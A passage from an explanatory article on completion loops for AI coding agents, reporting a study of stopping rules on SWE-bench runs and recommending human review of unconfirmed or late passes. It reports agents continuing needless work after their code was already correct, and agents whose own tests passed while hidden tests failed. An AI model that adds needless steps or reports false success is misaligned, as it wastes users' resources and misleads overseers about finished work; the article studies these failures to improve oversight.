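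Some conditions still need a person to check them. In Trail of Bits' search for bugs in the Rust compiler, one model judged whether a possible bug was a real security risk, then a different model looked for a working demonstration. People reviewed whatever passed both checks before reporting it to the Rust project. For the refund, a person should review any run that ends as blocked, unconfirmed or out of turns. Macedo argues that a goal resting entirely on taste, such as writing a Nobel-worthy novel, doesn't belong in a loop at all, because there is no reproducible check for when to stop.

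### What has been measured

The documentation for the five products doesn't report how often their loops end in a false pass, and no published study appears to have measured this for any of them. Andrade and colleagues came close with a test of judge feedback on web tasks, but they measured how often the agent succeeded, not how often the judge stopped it too early.

The most detailed results on stopping concern whether coding agents could have stopped sooner. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open models on SWE-bench Verified. They replayed the runs and scored the intermediate versions of the code with hidden tests. They could then work out what the agent would have submitted under each stopping rule, and what resources it would have used, without running the model again.

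With a simple agent program called mini-SWE-agent, the study's main model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran 18 more commands after its own tests first passed. Those commands made up 42 percent of the cost of the runs, and in at least 80 percent of the runs the agent submitted the code it already had at the first pass. But stopping there would have been risky, because the hidden tests failed in about 30 percent of the runs in which the agent's own tests had passed.

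Asking a model when to stop worked less well than counting test results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Ask the agent after its first passing test | It chose to submit in 6 to 7 percent of 439 cases |
| Ask a fresh copy of the same model | Cost fell by 14.0 percent |
| Stop when the same code has passed twice | Cost fell by 20.8 percent on the same runs as the fresh judge |

When the agent chose to continue, its code had already passed the hidden tests in 61 to 72 percent of cases. Its self-judgement in this experiment was therefore too cautious, the opposite of the false success that completion loops are meant to prevent. In a repeat on 386 new runs, the rule of two passes saved 22.8 percent, but the agent solved 1.0 percentage point fewer tasks, and the sample was too small to rule out a loss of more than two points.

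Whether further work helps depends on the agent. Yang and colleagues write the change in the share of tasks solved as

Δ*Q* = −*r* · *u* · *δ*,

where *r* is here the share of runs that the rule stops, *u* is the share of those in which the agent would later have changed its code, and *δ* is the net share of those changes that would have turned a failure into a success. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, *δ* was negative, because its later changes broke more correct code than they repaired. A judge that kept rejecting this model's good work would probably make the results worse.

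Abandoning runs that will fail could save almost as much as stopping when the work is done. In tests by Yang and colleagues, perfect hindsight, which no agent has, would have cut Qwen3.6-27B's costs in mini-SWE-agent by 75 percent. Stopping successful runs as soon as the code was correct accounted for 39 percentage points of that saving, and abandoning the 30 percent of runs that never succeeded accounted for the other 36. The tests used only open models, with extended reasoning switched off where possible, so the figures may not apply to Claude Code or Codex.

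A team that uses a completion loop can collect the missing figures itself by recording the round in which each run passed and checking a random sample of passes against the environment state. If passes in later rounds are wrong much more often than passes in the first, the team should lower the round limit or have a person review late passes.
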